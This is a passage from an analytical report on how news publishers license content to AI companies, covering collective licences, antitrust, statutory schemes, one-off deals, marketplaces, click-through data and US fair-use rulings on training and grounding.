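Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), a British non-profit, began asking publishers in March 2026 to opt in to a collective licence covering both training and grounding. Its partner, the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), built an online store where AI companies can get the licensed text (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*). A society that collects authors' royalties is also involved. The scheme is meant to supplement direct deals, according to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*.

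Collective licensing is aimed at publishers that no AI company approaches. Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) told the UK Parliament that direct deals tended to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers.

PLS's chief executive, Tom West, gave Tobitt three reasons why large AI companies would buy licences: publishers are blocking more crawlers, a licence reduces legal risk, and developers need people to keep producing good material. The first is only partly true so far, since most popular websites still let bots through, and the second depends on the courts. In March, the CLA was only in early discussions with AI companies.

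PLS already has experience paying large numbers of publishers. It distributes more than £50 million a year, according to Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers*. Media Operator's *Collective Licensing Wants to Help Publishers Scrape Back Revenue From AI Companies* puts its membership at roughly 4,500 publishers, so an even split would give each about £11,000. Nobody could yet calculate how much AI licensing would add.

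The clearest demand again comes from businesses using AI internally. A Media Operator reported that PLS has seen "a significant and growing" licensing market there. In the US, the Copyright Clearance Center added AI rights to its annual corporate licences in mid-2024, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. Like Factiva, these bodies could offer the extra right to customers who were already paying them.

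An AI company may still need several collective licences. Some British magazine publishers license their work through NLA Media Access, which was considering a separate AI scheme. If rival collectives offered similar articles, they could undercut each other just as individual publishers do.

### Antitrust and individual control

Competitors who agree on a price usually risk breaking antitrust law, and Crowell & Moring's *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* names this as a risk of collective licensing. A music case, *BMI v. CBS* (1979), offers some protection as a precedent. The US Supreme Court held that a blanket licence is not automatically illegal price-fixing. It noted that the licence gave buyers immediate access to a whole catalogue, which no single composer could sell, and that composers could still license their songs separately. But courts can still weigh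 a particular licence's harm to competition against its benefits, and both ASCAP and BMI have operated for decades under court-supervised settlements with the government.

The ILC's members can also sell separately, which should help it legally. But this weakens the collective, because a buyer that dislikes the blanket fee can approach the most useful members one at a time. Members would have far more power if they all agreed to refuse separate deals and block any company that didn't buy, but that would look much more like an illegal boycott.

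A publisher also gives up some control over price. In a voluntary collective licence, the collective negotiates the rates, though owners can sometimes decide afterwards whether to join, according to News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025). The ILC gives its members that choice, which protects a newspaper from a bad deal but means the collective cannot promise a buyer its full catalogue.

Large publishers have the most reason not to join a collective. A company like News Corp would not want to exchange its OpenAI deal for a share under common rules. Small newspapers have little to lose, since Boyden is probably right that most publishers now receive almost nothing. But an AI company could more easily do without a collective made up mainly of small newspapers.

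### When the buyer refuses

An AI company that refuses the ILC's licence can argue fair use and may win, whereas a radio station that plays songs without a licence can expect to lose in court. The collective can make refusal more inconvenient by controlling access to articles, but this works only for articles the AI company can't find elsewhere. Digiday reported that the ILC has been working with the network company Fastly to let in bots whose operators have agreed to license the content.

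Even a willing buyer may later stop paying. Enders Analysis' *AI, press and licensing* (2024) warned that time-limited deals without a "legal backstop" were precarious, citing publishers' experience with Meta.

Australia and Canada have tried to provide such a backstop through bargaining codes for search engines and social networks. Under Australia's 2021 code, the government can designate a platform, which must then negotiate with news businesses. If talks fail, an arbitration panel chooses one side's final offer. Either side risks losing if its offer is extreme, so both have a reason to be reasonable. Google and Meta signed deals before the government designated any platform, but Meta said in 2024 that it would not renew its deals.

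Canada's Online News Act of 2023 had mixed results. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram rather than pay. Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year to a single collective, which divides the money mainly by journalists' working hours, with limits on what broadcasters can receive. Under that rule, unlike with usage-based payments, the regional newspaper would earn money for the weeks its reporters spent on the faulty repairs even if no driver ever asked about them.

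AI companies could make the same threat to withdraw if a code covered them, though withdrawing would be harder for a company that sells up-to-date answers.

Under a statutory licence, companies can use protected works without asking, but they must pay a fee on terms the government sets. Buyers therefore can't refuse to pay for a use the licence covers. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) recommended such a licence for AI training. In its economic model, the best fee balances AI's value against the cost of producing new work, and takes into account the cost of running the licensing system. It also considers how far opt-in and opt-out rules would leave AI companies with unrepresentative training data.

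Under a statutory licence, publishers would be sure of payment, but they could not refuse to license their work, and a fee set too low would apply to everyone. The News/Media Alliance handout calls statutory licences "generally disfavored". Chambers adds that compulsory terms are less flexible and may hold back markets that would otherwise develop.

Dividing the money from training licenses is also a problem. The law professor Matthew Sag argues that one work adds almost nothing to a very large collection. The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3. Sag also argues that an ASCAP for language models would fail because nobody can reliably trace which works contributed to an output. The difficulty of tracing is a strong objection to payment by use for training, but a weaker one for grounding, where the system can record which articles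 it retrieved. A collective could also avoid tracing by dividing training fees according to journalists' hours, as in Canada.

Proposals for a compulsory payment have continued in Europe. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes a collective payment for training, arguing that even a well-functioning licensing market could not cover most of the content used. Mistral, itself an AI developer, had called for a European content levy earlier in the year.

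The European Parliament took a milder approach in a resolution of 10 March 2026, urging the European Commission to facilitate voluntary collective licences and make AI companies disclose more about their use of protected works, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*. Under its proposal, if a company failed to disclose enough, courts would presume infringement unless the company proved otherwise. An AI company could still refuse a licence, but it would find it harder to use a publisher's work secretly. The resolution does not oblige the Commission to propose the rule.

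## Have marketplaces replaced lawsuits and one-off deals?

Marketplaces had not replaced lawsuits and one-off deals by early December 2026. Publishers kept suing AI companies and signing one-off deals after February, and the largest reported sums came from those deals. Many publishers also joined marketplaces, but few gave up the older approaches.

### Deals, suits and sign-ups in 2026

At least seven one-off deals between news publishers and AI companies became public during the year, most of them after the February articles about marketplaces. Davies (2026), in *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, reported the latest deal on 30 November, citing two unnamed people. Condé Nast, which publishes Vogue and The New Yorker, is also one of the seven publishers Microsoft named in the pilot of its Publisher Content Marketplace (PCM).

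| Came to light | Publisher | AI company | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year for three years |
| By June | Reach | Amazon | Payment by use |
| By June | Folha | Google | None |
| June | Folha | OpenAI | Settled Folha's lawsuit |
| July | Nine | Microsoft | For use in Copilot |
| November | Associated Press | Anthropic | None |
| November | Condé Nast | Meta | Several years |

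Anthropic's deal with the Associated Press was the first in which it paid a news publisher, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). Anthropic had previously relied on fair use for training, and Ehsan linked the decision to pay to election night. The AP is one of the few organizations that count votes across the United States. If the deal covers election results, Anthropic paid for data it could not easily have found elsewhere.

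Apple may have added many more one-off deals. At the end of November, Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* reported that Apple had offered partnerships for its assistant Siri to more than 20 news organizations. Some were local, which is unusual for such deals. Apple did not disclose what it would pay.

New lawsuits are harder to count. In June, Tobitt's list of deals and suits for Press Gazette included a new suit by CNN against Perplexity. It also placed suits against OpenAI by Encyclopaedia Britannica and a Danish media body above the Times's December 2025 suit against Perplexity. If the list runs from newest to oldest, those two suits also date from 2026.

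In June, some British publishers planned to add contracts to their website terms that allow crawling only for search, bill AI companies that scraped for other purposes, and sue those that didn't pay, according to *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026).

Nobody is known to keep a count of marketplace sign-ups. Companies publish large numbers, such as the ILC's 3,000 members and ProRata's 500 publishers, but joining is usually free and doesn't guarantee income. As of September, Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing deals, knew of no payments to ProRata's publishers (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). Comparing 500 sign-ups with seven deals is therefore of little use in judging which route earns publishers money.

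People Inc.'s accounts are a better guide, because the company sells content both through marketplaces and in one-off deals. According to Davies, it reported $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue for the third quarter of 2026 and named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors. Davies did not mention Microsoft as a contributor, which is weak evidence that Microsoft's marketplace, PCM, brought in less.

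### What the trackers miss

Kelly's log had reached 99 deals by September 2026. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the Australian publisher Man of Many, cited a different count of about 50 deals worth roughly $3 billion since 2023 in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026).

Much of the difference between the counts probably comes from what each includes. Kelly's log includes Yelp's deal with OpenAI, although Yelp publishes customer reviews, not news. Its first entry is a $100 million arrangement between The New York Times and Google, whereas Axios described the Times's 2025 agreement with Amazon as the newspaper's first AI licence.

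The $3 billion comes to an average of $60 million a deal, but Purcell said the money was concentrated in a few dozen global brands. He said a mid-sized independent publisher might get "low hundreds of thousands a year at best", and that AI companies weren't calling.

Trackers also miss deals that both sides keep quiet. In November, *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026) relayed a report that the Belgian group Mediahuis had secretly made a €40 million deal with Google. It is unclear how much of the deal concerns AI. Condé Nast's deal with Meta became public only because its departing chief executive mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people.

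A list of signings also doesn't show which deals have ended. Axel Springer signed a three-year deal with OpenAI in December 2023, which should be expiring about now. A renewal at a similar price would be good evidence that one-off deals can last.

Kelly's log shows a change in what publishers sell. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, while in 2026 training was the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable, because a deal can include training but emphasize something else, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. But it fits the shift toward grounding in the 2025 deals, and it means publishers increasingly sell the same thing through one-off deals and marketplaces.

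### Why large publishers use several routes

| Publisher | Suing | One-off deals include | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condé Nast | Cohere | OpenAI, Meta | PCM |
| News Corp | Perplexity | OpenAI, Meta | Owns Factiva |
| The New York Times | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity | Amazon | None known |
| CNN | Perplexity | Meta | None known |
| Associated Press | None known | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | PCM |

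A large publisher can deal with different AI companies in different ways. Condé Nast can sue Cohere over copies it says Cohere has already made, and license future articles to Meta. It can still sell to smaller buyers through PCM.

Marketplaces are meant for sales too small to justify negotiating a separate deal. Meta is a large enough customer to justify months of negotiation. It wants its assistant Muse, which had more than 10 million downloads in its first 40 days, to help people shop. David Buttle, the consultant, told Davies that product and lifestyle journalism like Condé Nast's could support those features. But suppose a start-up's shopping assistant uses a Vogue review of winter boots 2,000 times a month. At half a cent per use, the start-up would owe Condé Nast $10 a month, so the sale would be worthwhile only if it cost almost nothing to arrange.

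One-off deals can also include terms that would be hard to offer in a standard marketplace contract. Yelp's agreement lets people request a quote from a plumber inside a ChatGPT answer, so Yelp gains a customer as well as a fee. Kelly expects the Times to settle with OpenAI on similar terms, with OpenAI selling the newspaper's subscriptions, games and recipes inside its answers. Publishers can also be paid by use without a marketplace, as Reach is under its deal with Amazon.

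Suing can help a publisher get a deal. Folha, a Brazilian newspaper, signed a commercial agreement with OpenAI that ended its lawsuit against the company, shortly after announcing a deal with Google. The lawsuit gave OpenAI an extra reason to sign. But OpenAI has signed with dozens of publishers that never sued, and the terms are secret, so it is unclear whether Folha got a better price by going to court.

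Publishers can use evidence of scraping either to sue AI companies or to sell them licences. In October, NLA Media Access, a British licensing body, launched a free service that identifies companies scraping a publisher's site, so that the publisher can seek a licence or take legal action (Brooker, 2026, *Free AI-scraping detection service to help publishers sign or sue*). Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* argues that publishers negotiated better deals after they blocked crawlers and learned which pages AI companies wanted. Cloudflare sells the blocking tools, but the argument is plausible, because a publisher that knows which pages a company tried to fetch, and how often, has a better idea of what to charge.

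Mid-sized publishers often can't afford to use every route. Kelly observes that big publishers have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them, while those in the middle have neither advantage. Man of Many, which has no large AI deal, shares revenue with ProRata and uses TollBit to measure bot traffic. For publishers like this, a marketplace may replace one-off deals simply because no AI company offers them a deal.

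### Did one-off deals protect traffic?

Publishers hoped that one-off deals would bring readers as well as money, since AI companies agreed to credit and link to them. TollBit's data show that publishers with deals had an advantage in click-through, which shrank but did not disappear. Radsch's commentary for Brookings goes further than the data, saying that the advantage was large at first but had "essentially evaporated" by the last quarter of 2025.

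| | Early 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers with deals | 8.8 percent (first quarter) | 1.33 percent |
| Publishers without deals | 0.8 percent (second quarter) | 0.27 percent |

The lower row covers publishers without deals, according to TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026), although Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* presents it as the rate for AI tools in general. If TollBit is right, publishers with deals still had about five times the click-through rate of those without at the end of the year. *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* (Buttle, October 2025) had put the ratio at almost seven for publishers with OpenAI deals. The two comparisons may not cover the same AI products, so the change from seven to five is only approximate.

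TollBit also seems to use "click-through rate" in an unusual way. In its *State of the Bots* report for the second quarter of 2025, it puts the rate below 1 percent and says AI products fetch 135 pages for each visitor they send. One visitor per 135 fetches is 0.74 percent, so TollBit is apparently dividing visitors by fetches. A click-through rate normally divides clicks by the number of times people saw the link.

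TollBit's rate falls when AI companies fetch more pages, even if readers click just as often. This probably explains part of the decline. In the first quarter of 2025, ChatGPT made 10 percent more fetches per page from publishers with OpenAI deals than from others, and in the second quarter it made 88 percent more. If both groups' visitor numbers had stayed the same, that change alone would have cut the rate for publishers with deals by about 41 percent relative to the rate for the others.

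Another cause, TollBit suggests, is that as OpenAI signed more publishers, each got a smaller share of the prominent positions ChatGPT gave its partners. This may explain the early fall. But according to Buttle, OpenAI appeared to have stopped signing deals early in 2025, at around 40 partners, so new deals don't easily explain why the rate kept falling until December.

The deals may not have caused all of the original advantage either. OpenAI mostly signed famous publishers, and people may be more likely to click on a name they know.

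The extra readers from a deal were worth little. At late-2025 rates, if an AI product fetched a newspaper's articles 10,000 times, the newspaper would get 133 visitors with a deal and 27 without. At two cents a page view, the additional 106 would bring in about $2, and even at the early rates the difference would have been around $16. A marketplace that charged half a cent per fetch would pay the newspaper $50.

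### What the courts have decided about training

The courts have not settled whether AI companies need licences for training, and the main rulings so far differ. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies that had trained models on books. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had presented too little evidence of harm, but he said copying books for training without permission would often be illegal. He was most concerned about market dilution, in which a model trained on novels helps people produce so many competing books that the originals sell fewer copies.

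Both judges refused to count lost fees for training licences as harm to the authors. They considered the argument circular, because authors lose a fee only if the law entitles them to charge one. The U.S. Copyright Office was more willing to count such losses. If other courts follow the judges, the growth of licensing will help publishers in suits over training much less than many of them hope.

Anthropic later settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The payment was for how Anthropic obtained the books, since Alsup had already ruled that training on them was fair use. For news, the closest parallel is getting around a paywall. In documents unsealed in the Times case, a researcher described bypassing the newspaper's paywall, and OpenAI's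 president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice", according to Pachal.

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS Intelligence did not make fair use of Westlaw's summaries of court cases when it trained a rival legal search tool on them. The Rio Times reported that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't decide whether OpenAI may train on news. Publishers can still use the court's reasoning where an AI product competes directly with the work it copied.

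None of these decisions binds the New York court hearing the Times's case. As of early November, that court had not issued summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) on fair use, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The publishers claim the companies infringed 10.8 million works. At the normal US statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion. The real figure could be far lower, because only works registered in time qualify and a court might count a whole newspaper issue as one work. Still, the risk gives OpenAI a reason to settle, and Kelly predicts it will do so before going public.

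Microsoft asked the court to rule in its favour on training (Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The US Justice Department supported the companies, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*), though the judge can reject the department's view. The news organizations asked the court not to declare training fair use, arguing that the companies wanted a world where they could freely copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

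The unsealed documents also include a 2023 memo in which Brent Hecht, a director at Microsoft, called the taking of people's work "the largest theft of labor in human history". The memo embarrasses Microsoft, but fair use does not depend on one employee's opinion. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period". His comment may matter more because it bears directly on whether those products harm the market for the originals.

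### Why a ruling on training may leave grounding open

Courts judge fair use separately for each use, so the court could find that training is fair and grounding is not. During training, the software uses the regional newspaper's investigation of the bridge repairs, along with millions of other texts, to adjust a model that may never mention the bridge. In grounding, the system copies the investigation to answer a driver's question about the bridge with a summary. That summary serves nearly the same purpose as the article and may replace a visit to the newspaper's site.

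Pachal noted that even the Justice Department conceded that an output that reconstructs and spreads an original work "may not be transformative". He thinks AI search comes close to that description.

But publishers could also lose on grounding. Copyright does not protect facts, and an assistant that says in its own words that the bridge closes in June has repeated only a fact. The newspaper would have a stronger claim over the copies the system made to produce that answer, or over a summary that closely followed the investigation. The court might therefore allow short factual answers and require licences for detailed summaries, leaving marketplaces with a smaller but more valuable product to sell.

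### What each outcome would do to marketplace prices

An AI company will pay for clean, current text and for protection against a lawsuit. The most it should pay per use is roughly

value of a clean supply + (chance of losing in court × cost per use of losing).

Suppose a clean supply is worth 0.1 cents per use, and losing in court over grounding would cost 2 cents per use. The table shows how a ruling might change the most the company would pay for ten thousand answers about the bridge. All the numbers are invented.

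| Ruling | Chance of losing over grounding | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30 percent | $70 |
| Training is fair use | 20 percent | $50 |
| Training is not fair use | 50 percent | $110 |
| Grounding is fair use | 0 percent | $10 |
| Grounding is not fair use | 100 percent | $210 |

A ruling on grounding affects the price most because PCM sells grounding. Even after such a ruling, competition from the television station could push the price of the closing dates well below $210, while the investigation might sell for close to that amount.

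If the court decided that training required licences, AI companies would need rights to huge collections of text. They would probably buy those rights through large one-off deals or collectives, so most of the money would bypass a marketplace like Microsoft's. If the court decided that training required no licence, the many one-off deals that emphasize training would lose much of their value at renewal. More publishers would then try to sell grounding rights, and the competition could lower marketplace prices.

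If AI companies faced no legal risk, publishers would be competing with the very low price of scraped text. Purcell told AdNews that Bright Data, a scraping company, offers news articles from $250 per 100,000, or a quarter of a cent each. At that rate, Man of Many's archive of 10,000 articles, which cost millions to produce, would sell for $25. Purcell called this the floor for every negotiation because US courts had found such scraping legal, but that overstates the rulings. Meta and X lost their cases against Bright Data in 2024, but neither case decided whether copying news articles infringes copyright.

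A settlement between the Times and OpenAI would end the newspaper's claim without a ruling that other publishers could use, and AI companies might feel safer with their best-funded opponent out of the case. If the Times's price became public, the largest publishers could cite it in their own negotiations. A small newspaper selling through a marketplace would gain much less, because it has neither the Times's archive nor its ability to sue.
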